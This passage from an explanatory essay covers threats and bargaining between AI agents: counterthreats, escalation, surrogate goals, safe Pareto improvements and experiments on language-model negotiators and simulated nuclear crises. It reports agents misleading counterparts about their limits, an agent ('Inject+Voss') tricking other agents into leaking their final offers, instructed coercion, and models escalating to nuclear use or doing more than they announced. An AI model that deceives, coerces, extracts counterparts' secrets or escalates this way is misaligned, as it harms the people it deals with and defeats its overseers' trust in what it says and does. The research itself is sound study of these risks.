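Bob can improve his chances by making it more expensive to threaten him. If he is certain to answer Alice's button with his own from Baumann's example, which costs her $2,000 and him $1,000, this *counterthreat* changes the costs as follows:

| | Without the counterthreat | With the counterthreat |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's loss if she executes her threat | $500 | $2,500 |
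| Bob's loss if she does | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Total loss | $10,500 | $13,500 |
| Chance of getting $1,000 that makes Alice's threat worthwhile | above 33% | above 71% |

The counterthreat deters Alice unless she is fairly confident that Bob will pay, but it makes failure worse for both of them. If Bob never pays, the counterthreat benefits him when it prevents more than one in eleven of the threats that would otherwise be carried out against him. To reduce their combined losses, it has to prevent more than two in nine.

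It also makes probabilistic yielding less dangerous. Bob can now pay up to 71% of the time, instead of 33%, without making Alice's threat profitable. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $3,860 on average instead of $7,000, even though a failed threat costs him more than before.

The counterthreat has the same credibility problem as the original threat. After Alice has pressed her button, Bob would lose another $1,000 by pressing his, and he wouldn't get back what he has already lost. Baumann thinks it is psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. But a software agent has no natural desire for revenge, so Bob would have to program it to retaliate and let Alice verify that he had. If she commits before she learns that he has done this, the counterthreat can't deter her and only adds $3,000 to the damage.

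Bob could instead punish Alice for making the threat, even if she doesn't carry it out. This might deter bluffers too, but it is risky if his agent can't reliably tell threats from warnings such as the mortgage lender's letter.

### How disputes escalate

Alice may respond to Bob's resistance with a larger threat. If she could destroy $100,000 instead of $10,000, Bob's critical risk would fall from 10% to 1%. A threatener who isn't fully believed may therefore find it easier to threaten more harm than to become more believable.

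She can also carry out part of the threat to show that she is serious, a tactic Baumann mentions. For example, she might destroy $1,000 of Bob's money and then repeat her demand. If Bob retaliates in the same way, both lose money to show that they are willing to lose more.

When both sides hold out, they can use up nearly everything they are fighting over. Suppose Alice and Bob both claim a $1,000 deposit, and every day that both hold out costs each of them $100. If only one gives up, the other gets the deposit, and if both give up on the same day, neither gets it. They can't recover the money they have already lost, so they face the same choice every day.

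In the symmetric equilibrium, Alice and Bob each have a 1/11 chance of giving up each day. Holding out for another day therefore has a 1/11 chance of winning $1,000 and a 10/11 chance of costing $100, so the average gain is zero. On average, both hold out for nearly five days and together lose about $950, almost as much as the $1,000 they are fighting over.

This calculation again assumes that each agent knows how determined the other is. If each believes that the other has a one-in-five chance of giving up on any given day, holding out seems worth $120 a day (0.2 × $1,000 − 0.8 × $100), so both hold out until one changes its mind or runs out of money. Talking may not help, because an agent about to give up would also claim that it never would.

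False beliefs about who would win a fight can prevent a settlement in a similar way. Suppose the yard behind the shops is worth $100,000, and a lawsuit over who owns it would cost each side $10,000. If both think Alice has an 80% chance of winning, she expects $70,000 from going to court and Bob expects $10,000. Both would prefer any settlement that gives her between $70,000 and $90,000. But if Bob thinks he has a 50% chance, he won't accept less than $40,000, and Alice still wants at least $70,000. No settlement can give them both what they expect from a lawsuit, so they go to court.

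The parties may waste money on the ability to make threats, even if nobody ever carries one out. Under Nash's theory of bargaining with threats, each extra dollar of damage that Alice can do to Bob earns her 50 cents. Suppose each can pay $400 for a device that would do $1,000 of extra damage to the other. The table shows how buying the device changes what each ends up with. Alice's amount is listed first.

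| | Bob buys the device | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alice buys the device | −$400, −$400 | +$100, −$500 |
| Alice doesn't | −$500, +$100 | $0, $0 |

Alice and Bob each do better by buying, whatever the other does, so both spend $400. Their bargaining positions are the same as before, but they could now do each other more damage if the talks failed.

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, and both would gain from an enforceable agreement not to buy the device. But each would have to check that the other was keeping the agreement, which is difficult if the device is a program that its owner can copy and hide. Baumann adds that preparing a counterthreat may look exactly like preparing a threat. Bob may want the device only to defend himself, but Alice can't be sure of that, so she has a reason to buy one too.

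## Can a failed threat be made harmless?

Most of the policies so far are meant to make executed threats rarer. None can rule them out, and if Alice does press her button, Bob loses $10,000 and she loses $500 for nothing. Another approach is to leave the bargaining as it is and change what happens when it fails.

### Burning money instead of pressing the button

Alice's button gives her leverage only because Bob's agent wants to stop her from pressing it. Bob could tell the agent to try just as hard to stop something harmless to him, such as Alice burning $500 of her own money. Burning the money costs her as much as pressing the button, so she can demand $1,000 and threaten to burn $500 instead, and the agent will be exactly as likely to pay. If it pays, the result is the same as with the button. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $500 and Bob loses nothing.

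The harmless goal Bob has added is a *surrogate goal*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that fears death threats and decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. He hopes extortionists will then threaten to make the sphere instead.

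The table shows Bob's average loss each time Alice threatens him, if she always carries out a threat that he refuses.

| Bob's policy | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to burn $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Pay one time in three | $7,000 | $333 |
| Never pay | $10,000 | $0 |

Alice does equally well in both columns. The surrogate goal doesn't stop her from extorting money, and Baumann says it solves only one part of the problem. But it combines well with probabilistic yielding, whose main drawback was the $7,000.

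Since Alice does equally well either way, she might still choose the button. DiGiovanni suggests making the harmless threat slightly cheaper for her. For example, Bob's agent could respond to a threat to burn $490 as it would to the button, so that Alice saves $10 whenever a threat fails. The discount should be small, because it also makes threatening Bob slightly more attractive. It may have to be larger if Alice doubts that the agent cares about burnt money.

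Bob could instead make his agent less willing to pay when Alice threatens to use the button. But as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, a threatener may overlook the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence. Alice would then threaten to use the real button against a more stubborn agent than Bob would otherwise have chosen.

None of this helps against warnings. The mortgage lender wants the house, so it has no reason to burn money instead of repossessing.

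### What a surrogate goal has to get right

Alice has to believe that Bob's agent cares about burnt money. If she thinks the goal is fake, she will threaten to press the button, and Bob is no better off. Bob might also pretend to have the goal so that Alice makes threats he can safely ignore, but she may realize he is pretending.

Once the agent has the surrogate goal, it has a reason to hide it, because Alice can't exploit a goal she doesn't know about. It also has a reason to delete the goal or protect it with another surrogate. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the agent with the goal from the start. The agent must also be committed to keeping the goal. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, since it could follow the policy of treating burnt money as if it mattered.

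The goal also shouldn't affect what the agent does when nobody is making threats. Bob doesn't want his agent to spend his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Baumann's platinum sphere avoids this problem because such a sphere hardly ever occurs. The goal could instead become active only when someone makes a threat, but then the agent would have the difficult task of telling threats from ordinary trade.

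Alice might also threaten both to press the button and to burn $500. Baumann thinks a goal that can grow is safer than one with a fixed size. If the agent minds $5,000 of burnt money more than $500, Alice can put more pressure on it by threatening to burn more, and she has less reason to return to the button threat.

The hardest requirement is *neutrality*, which means that adopting the surrogate goal should not change how attractive it is to threaten Bob. Bob will get more threats if the goal makes them more attractive, but if it makes them less attractive, threateners may punish him for adopting it by harming something he really cares about.

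*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) uses Nash's bargaining solution to measure what a mistake would cost. The target again pays half the difference between its own loss from an executed threat, *T*, and the threatener's, *C*, but now scaled by the threat's credibility α, which is between 0 and 1:

*R* = α(*T* − *C*)/2.

For a fully credible button threat, this gives the same $4,750 as before. Now suppose that pressing the button is illegal, and that for Alice the risk of prosecution is as bad as losing another $1,500. Pressing then costs her $2,000, so Bob would pay $4,000. If his agent minds her burning $500 just as much as it minds the button, she can make a threat that costs her only $500 to carry out, and he pays $4,750. To stay neutral, the agent should treat a threat to burn money like the button threat only if she threatens to burn $2,000.

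Bob may not know how much Alice fears prosecution. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this kind of private information as an obstacle. Suppose some threateners consider pressing the button as bad as losing $500, and others consider it as bad as losing $2,000. If Bob's agent treats burning $500 as equivalent to pressing the button, the second group gets a threat that costs less to carry out. If the agent sets the amount at $2,000, the first group will keep threatening to press the button.

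Surrogate goals are also harder to use when a threat has several targets. Baumann gives the example of a woman whose relatives also want her to stay alive, so that a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against any one of these goals affects only one person, so the extortionist may still prefer to threaten her life. The relatives would have to coordinate, but each might gain by choosing a goal that attracts fewer threats.

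Baumann also considers a surrogate goal whose violation would be good, not just harmless. For example, Bob's agent could treat a $500 donation to Bob's favourite charity as a disaster. If Alice's threat failed, the charity would get $500. However, the agent might also discourage donations that have nothing to do with threats, and Baumann thinks this variant is particularly likely to break.

### Safe Pareto improvements

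Bob can adopt a surrogate goal on his own. If both sides are willing to change how their agents bargain, they can protect themselves from each other's threats at the same time.

Suppose a shop between Alice's and Bob's falls vacant, and each of their agents either claims it or gives way. If only one claims it, that principal gains $2,000. If both give way, they share the shop and gain $1,000 each. If both claim it, they go to court, which costs each of them $5,000. Now the principals give their agents two new instructions:

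1. If the other agent has the same instructions, send a letter instead of suing. When both agents send a letter claiming the shop, a mediator charges each side $500 and the shop stays empty.
2. Choose between claiming and giving way as if this clash cost $5,000, not $500.

| What the agents do | Result with lawsuits | Result with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Both claim | −$5,000 each | −$500 each |
| Only one claims | $2,000 for the one that claims, $0 for the other | The same |
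| Both give way | $1,000 each | The same |

The agents weigh the same numbers as before, so they make the same choices. If they would have clashed, each principal is $4,500 better off. Otherwise, nothing changes. Alice and Bob can see this without knowing how likely a clash is or which of them would have won the shop.

A change of this kind is a *safe Pareto improvement*. It leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2022. The example resembles their Demand Game, which DiGiovanni describes as something like a surrogate goal on both sides. (The amounts here are invented.)

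The second instruction is essential. The table shows what happens in the symmetric equilibrium, where both agents claim the shop with the same probability.

| | Chance that each agent claims | Chance of a clash | Average for each principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | 1/6 | 3% | $833 |
| Letters, with both instructions | 1/6 | 3% | $958 |
| Letters, with only the first instruction | 2/3 | 44% | $333 |

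If the agents bargain knowing that a clash costs only $500, they clash so often that both principals do worse than they did with lawsuits. Reducing the cost of conflict is safe only if the agents keep bargaining as if conflict were still expensive.

The argument assumes that agents respond to the structure of a game, not its labels. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally. If two games have the same structure, and neither contains an option that is always worse than another, the agents will play them in matching ways. An agent that is bolder when writing letters than when filing lawsuits would violate this assumption.

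Choosing between two games normally requires predicting how people will play them. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or simply receive $5 each. The better option for them may depend on which of several equilibria they would reach in Chicken. A safe improvement is useful because it can be chosen without making that prediction.

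It also doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair, and disagreement about fairness is what made probabilistic yielding so wasteful. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties about to go to war over some territory. The parties could instead hold a lottery in which each one's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. They would have to agree on those chances, but not on who deserves the territory. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees historical precedents in single combat, where two champions fought in place of their armies, though it notes important differences.

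### Programs that renegotiate

Alice and Bob may also be able to arrange such an improvement through programs that read each other's code. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two agents scheduling a meeting for their principals. There are three possible slots, and the meeting takes place only if both agents choose the same one.

| Slot that both choose | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
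|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

If each principal thinks the other will probably give way, Alice's agent will insist on slot 1 and Bob's on slot 2, and both get nothing. A *renegotiation program* adds a second stage:

1. The program contains a default program, such as "always choose slot 1", and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones.
2. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its default.
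3. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
4. If both programs' rules replace that outcome with the same better one, they carry out the better one. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

If both rules replace a missed meeting with slot 3, Alice and Bob get 1 each instead of nothing. Each program still demands its favourite slot first, so neither has weakened its bargaining position.

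But the rules may not match. Alice's might replace a missed meeting with slot 3, while Bob's replaces it with a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each of them on average. The programs then fall back on their defaults and nobody meets. Alice and Bob now have to agree on a rule instead of a slot, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the *selection problem*.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program list several outcomes that it would accept:

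1. Alice's program lists every lottery between slots 1 and 3, including each slot for certain. Bob gets 1 from all of these, while Alice gets between 1 and 3.
2. Bob's program lists every lottery between slots 2 and 3. Alice gets 1 from all of these.
3. The programs choose from the outcomes that are on both lists. Here only slot 3 is on both, so they meet then.

Each of them gets at least 1, which is what they would have got by accepting the other's favourite slot. More generally, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent always has a version of its program that it likes at least as much as the original. If all the agents use these versions, none does worse than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands.

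Alice can safely include slot 3 because it gives Bob no more than he would get by conceding, so he has no reason to hold out. If she also listed the coin toss, Bob might drop slot 1 from his own list, knowing that she would settle for an average of 2, and she would lose her chance of getting 3. This is why the guarantee goes no higher, even if the programs can renegotiate for many rounds. Each program may concede only a little in every round because it expects the other to concede nearly everything in the last one.

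The value of the guarantee depends on how much worse conflict is than full concession. When Alice and Bob divide $10, an agent that fully concedes gets nothing, and two agents that both demand $6 also get nothing, so the guarantee doesn't help. If conflict also cost them $5 each, the guarantee would save each of them that $5.

In the button case, it would save much more. Bob loses $1,000 if he fully concedes, and Alice gets $0 if she fully concedes. If Bob refuses, he could give $1,000 to a charity that neither of them cares about, and Alice would not press the button. This would leave Bob $9,000 better off and Alice $500 better off than if she pressed it. But a failed threat would then cost Alice nothing, so she would have a reason to make more threats.

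The assumptions are demanding. The agents must commit at the same time, and each must be able to check both what the other's program does and what it would have done against other programs. The 2024 version also has a flaw, which DiGiovanni acknowledges in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda. It offers the minimum to any program that uses the same general method, so the other side has little to lose by bargaining harder. He thinks the remedy is to offer the minimum only to programs that don't respond to the offer by bargaining harder, but this still needs a formal check.

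### Why would anyone take part?

Everyone gains if everyone joins in a safe Pareto improvement, but each agent also needs its own reason to join. With a renegotiation program, both sides gain if they agree to the same improvement, and otherwise the program does what it would have done anyway. So joining can hurt an agent only if others treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that nobody will do this, because punishing a program that hasn't changed its behaviour would be pointless. DiGiovanni now reports the objection that, as in a commitment race, an agent may avoid studying its opponent closely and look only at a rough indicator, such as whether the other program renegotiates at all. It might then take willingness to renegotiate as a sign that it can safely demand more.

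Oesterheld has raised a different problem, which he calls a gap in the theoretical justification. Suppose Bob can leave his agent as it is, give it a surrogate goal, or commit it to never paying. Whatever Alice does, the surrogate goal is at least as good for Bob as leaving the agent as it is. But this doesn't show that the surrogate goal is better than never paying, so the argument still needs a reason for Bob to ignore that option.

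One answer is for Bob to adopt the surrogate goal first and decide on other commitments afterwards. If he then decides never to pay, a failed threat costs him nothing instead of $10,000. Renegotiation is another possible answer, because the results about it apply to any default program. Bob can put whatever policy he prefers, including never paying, inside a renegotiation program and do at least as well as he would with that policy alone, as long as nobody punishes him for doing so.

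### Will protection lead to higher demands?

The objection to Yudkowsky's bargaining procedure, that agents may demand more when they have less to fear from conflict, applies here too. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that Alice might impose before she agrees to take part:

- **Participation independence.** Bob's agent makes the same demands as it would have made if Alice had refused to take part.
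- **Foreknowledge independence.** Bob's agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known *in advance* that Alice would refuse.

An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose Bob's agent demands 60% whether or not Alice takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known she wouldn't. The agent chose the higher demand because it expected her to protect it from the consequences. If she refuses, both face a higher risk of real conflict than if nobody had thought of safe Pareto improvements.

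DiGiovanni leaves open which condition agents would insist on. If they need the stricter one, the order of decisions matters. An agent that already has the surrogate goal would lose something if a threat failed, so it doesn't want to provoke one. But if Bob chooses the demands first and adds the goal later, he knows when he makes them that failed threats won't hurt him.

Even then, Bob can change the agent. In the first table, a principal whose agent has a surrogate goal loses $1,000 by always paying and nothing by never paying, so Bob would like to tell his agent to refuse every threat to burn money. If Alice expects this, she will ignore the surrogate goal and threaten to press the button. If she has committed to the button and Bob has already made his agent more stubborn, he loses $10,000, the outcome the surrogate goal was supposed to prevent.

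This can happen without anyone deliberately cheating. Suppose thousands of principals use surrogate goals, and some of their agents happen to refuse threats more often than others. The principals of those agents lose less money, so other principals copy them or buy the same agents. Over time, refusal becomes more common, and threateners find that threatening to burn money no longer works.

To prevent this, Bob has to commit his agent to working out how it would respond if the button were the only threat available, and then responding to the harmless threat in the same way. A commitment to treat both threats alike is not enough. Bob must also be unable to change this policy later. Alice should not accept a weaker commitment, because the harmless threat would then be worth less to her than the button.

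Alice can't observe how Bob's agent would behave if nobody had invented surrogate goals. The commitment is easier to believe in an isolated dispute, or when the agent makes all its later decisions with the surrogate goal in place. For example, Alice and Bob could send lawyers to settle who gets the vacant shop, and sign a contract to pay them as if every clash cost $5,000. The lawyers would then have good reason to avoid clashes, even if their clients privately urged them to be tough. But Alice might still choose a more aggressive lawyer than she otherwise would have.

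Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements seem most reliable when one decision-maker adopts them early and can't revise them. They are least reliable in a market where principals keep replacing their agents with whichever ones earn the most, and commercial bargaining agents are likely to develop this way.

The 2026 agenda also warns that developers could rule out these methods by accident. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a conflict then left no human able to give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal even if everyone would gain from it. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for such cases. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to collect similar examples and to measure how much AI assistants can help with the research. So far it has found models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given plenty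 of background material.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe is the first experimental work on surrogate goals. They wanted to know whether a language model can respond to threats to burn money exactly as it responds to ordinary threats, without changing in other ways.

They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one of them, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, who owns a restaurant, to buy a listing in its directory. Each scenario came with three threats that would cost the threatener the same amount:

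- an ordinary threat, such as spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant
- a surrogate threat to burn the money
- a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

The model could only yield or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often it yielded.

The models' default behaviour caused problems in preliminary runs. Some models seemed never to yield to any threat. Giving such a model a surrogate goal is trivial, because it only has to refuse the new threats too. Others yielded indiscriminately, and even strong models often yielded to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that truly pointless threats are rare in the text that models learn from. A character in a story who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread probably has reason to think that the other person would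 mind.

The researchers therefore changed the prompts so that the models' answers varied more between scenarios, and told the models not to yield to pointless threats. The main results describe models given these prompts, and don't show how the models would respond to threats without them.

They then compared three main ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- **Prompting.** The prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
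- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it answers the matching ordinary threats. The researchers did this only with GPT-3.5, using about 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** A program calls the model up to three times, with a fresh conversation each time. The model first decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the message as the matching ordinary threat. Finally, it responds to the rewritten message without seeing the original.

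The scaffolding uses fresh conversations so that nothing in the last call reveals that the threat is a harmless surrogate. With that information, a model may refuse more often, because burnt money won't hurt its principal. Bob is tempted to make his agent more stubborn for the same reason.

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Three-step scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between answers to surrogate threats and the original answers to ordinary ones | Much the worst | Best | Close second |
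| Keeping answers to ordinary threats unchanged | Poor | Very good | Very good |
| Not yielding more to pointless threats | Varied between models | Generally good | Good |
| Average change in behaviour when there was no threat | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without | About 9% | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

For the last row, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the agent could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as one in which a bush fire was "threatening" a house with money inside. Scaffolding did best because the program passes on the message unchanged unless the first step detects a surrogate threat. This works like Baumann's goal, which becomes active only when someone makes a threat.

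Oesterheld and colleagues also used standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness to check whether the methods damaged the models' other abilities. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on these scores. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on some tests, apparently because it refused more questions. Prompting did not lower GPT-4's scores, but it made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements.

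Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 worked better with its own answers to ordinary threats than with GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 was the stronger model. Scaffolding with GPT-3.5 was hard to judge because the model often refused to rewrite the threats, leaving usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

Oesterheld and colleagues recommend scaffolding. It matched ordinary behaviour almost as well as fine-tuning, had the fewest side effects, and doesn't require access to the model's training. However, the models they name date from 2023 and 2024, so a simple prompt may work better with current ones. Newer models may also be better at recognising that a surrogate threat is harmless, which could make the fresh conversations more important.

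No agent played Alice in the experiment, so it didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or would switch from rumours to burning money. Alice would have to verify that Bob really runs all three steps and hasn't added a fourth that refuses the threat regardless of what the model decides. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future experiments measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would also test neutrality.

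Real disputes also offer more choices than yielding or refusing. If a competitor threatens to run negative advertisements, Bob's agent might plan a positive campaign to limit the damage. If the competitor threatens to burn money instead, there is no damage to limit, so it is unclear what the equivalent response would be.

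## How do language-model agents make and answer threats?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals with language models that had to respond to threats but not make them. Few other studies have tested threats between agents directly. Many more have measured related behaviour, such as how often agents walk away, how honest they are about the worst deal they would accept, and how much they concede.

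### Agents that almost always agree

Anyone who haggles over a price implicitly threatens to walk away, but language models seldom carry out that threat. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain against copies of themselves over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. The highest price the buyer would pay was always above the lowest price the seller would accept, so both sides could gain from a deal.

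The two agents bargained for up to six rounds. In each round, they exchanged messages and simultaneously named prices. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they had no deal after six rounds, both got nothing. Each model played 80 games in each of four conditions and failed to reach a deal in at most two games per condition.

The agents did mislead each other about their limits, though. In two conditions, one side knew both limits while the other knew only its own. GPT-5.2 rated the informed side's honesty about its limit from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one game, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price.

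Agents didn't benefit from misleading the other side. Game theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gains, but the table shows that the uninformed side took most of them.

| Model | Share of the gains for an uninformed buyer | Share of the gains for an uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
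| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side sets an ambitious price and the informed side concedes towards it. The worse-informed agent did better, as in the argument Baumann reported about worse predictors, but here it made no commitment.

Training can make agents tougher. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained models to maximise their profit, the models got better deals but became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, the result favoured sellers, and the two sides earned less in total than before training. In this game the total falls only when a deal fails, so the trained agents must have missed more deals. In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, by contrast, some agents that had learned to extort became more cooperative when they trained against each other.

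Language-model agents can lose much of what they are bargaining over by taking too long to agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models negotiated supply contracts in which only the buyer knew about demand. The agents agreed in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations, but they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution, and lost 21% to 34% of the gains to the delay.

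The weakest models also conceded too much. They accepted contracts that would lose them money in 19.2% of cases, compared with at most 0.6% for stronger models. A counterpart can exploit such agents without making a threat. For models this weak, Liang and Xu consider the most important safeguard to be an automatic check that each contract is profitable.

### What happens when people ask for toughness

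Principals may tell their agents to bargain harder than this. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 180,098 negotiations from an international competition in February 2025, in which 278 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. In the final round, every agent bargained with every other agent over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The agents all ran on the same model, so they differed only in their prompts.

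GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for *warmth* (being friendly and understanding) and *dominance* (being forceful and pressing one's own interests). Warm agents did better overall than cold ones because they reached deals more often, though in the rental and job negotiations they earned fewer points from the deals they reached.

Dominant agents got more out of each deal but reached fewer deals. An agent that gets 10% more from each deal gets less overall if it closes over 9% fewer deals. In the chair negotiations, where the only issue was price, dominant agents did better even when failed talks were counted. But in negotiations over several issues, warm agents created more value with their counterparts if they were less dominant.

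The most aggressive agents fared badly. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one called "The Art of the Deal", which was prompted to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to get much. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get as much as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and profiting from them.

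Language models will walk away from a counterpart that behaves badly enough. In an earlier analysis of the competition, the best agent overall reached a deal 81% of the time, one of the highest rates. This is well below the 98% or more in experiments where researchers wrote all the prompts, although the scenarios also differed.

Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, says in Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, that warmth may matter less when one side is much more powerful, because a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side treats it. Bob is in this position when Alice has her button. She doesn't need to be pleasant, because he can't protect his $10,000 by leaving.

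The competition also measured the style of the prompts, not the number of threats. A dominant agent might never have threatened anything beyond ending the talks. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways, so the results don't prove that warmth caused the extra deals.

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied coercion between agents that scheduled meetings for different users. They found that failed talks largely offset the gains from coercion. Because the agents had instructions to coerce, the experiment doesn't show how often they would do it unprompted. Smith and colleagues knew of no earlier study devoted to coercion between AI agents.

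An agent in the competition called "Inject+Voss" exploited a weakness that people don't share by tricking other agents into revealing their planned offers, including their final one. It then held out for terms at least that good. It was among the best agents at claiming value, but its counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 12%.

This agent may have succeeded because its prompt told it how to use what it learned. The informed agents in *Used Car Salesbots?*, which conceded too much, had to work that out for themselves. Such leaks are dangerous for the target of a threat. If Alice can get Bob's agent to reveal the most it would pay to stop her from pressing the button, she can demand exactly that amount.

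### Compared with people

People make different mistakes. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 216 people played a trading game in groups of three, and language models then played the same games. Each player started with chips of several colours, and most colours were worth different amounts to different players. Players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another.

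GPT-4o gained about as much from trading as people did, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained less. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, which suggests they cared about looking fair. But the models sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have left them worse off. Other players rarely rejected these offers.

Qian and colleagues also tested programs written for this game, which estimated what each chip was worth to the other players and chose the offer with the highest expected gain. These programs asked for more than they gave, and other players often rejected their offers, but the programs earned more than the people or the language models. The language models therefore gave up money to avoid rejection, even though nobody had threatened them. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may trade better.

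*LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, compared how people and four language models bargain. In six of its scenarios, one side had more power. People adapted to the situation and to the other side's behaviour. The models opened with extreme offers and then aimed for fixed points, regardless of which side had more power.

In both experiments, the models used their bargaining position poorly, even though the extreme opening offers in one seem to contradict the generosity that Qian and colleagues found in the other. This could be a serious weakness when an agent faces threats, because whether it should give in depends on how much each side stands to lose. An agent that ignores this might accept a large demand to avoid a trivial loss, or risk ruin by refusing a small one.

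Two of these studies differ on whether better models will solve the problem, but they measured different things. Shah and colleagues report that better models did not negotiate better. Liang and Xu found that stronger models created more value and almost never signed a contract that lost them money, but a model can learn to reject bad contracts without learning to judge which side has more power.

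### Simulated nuclear crises

In all of these experiments, agents that failed to reach a deal lost little more than the deal. Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated countries close to war. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reviews two such studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

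Payne's own experiment, also known as Project Kahn, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do.
2. It announced a move and privately chose one, which could be different.
3. Both moves took effect at the same time. Occasionally, a random accident made a move more aggressive than the model had intended, and only that model knew it was an accident.

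The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number, which the models did not see. All-out war was 1,000, and the eight concessions had negative numbers.

In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or put its weapons on alert, and in 95% of games both did. The table shows how often each model went further.

| Share of its games in which the model reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
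|---|---|---|---|
| Using tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatening strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents, though it had already chosen extreme moves. Gemini started its war deliberately.

These threats seldom worked. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level moves, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them. It did so after 18% of moves at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. If Bob gave in to Alice's button threat only a quarter of the time, and she always pressed when he refused, she would lose $125 per threat on average. The threats that succeeded came from models that had already shown they would follow through.

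No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Their mildest move was to return to the starting position, which they chose 6.9% of the time. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Part of the reason may also be that the game always had a winner and a loser, so the models were not bargaining toward a deal that would benefit both.

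Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude was reliable when the stakes were low, but when they were higher it usually did more than it had announced. With such an agent, harm it never mentioned is a bigger concern than bluffing.

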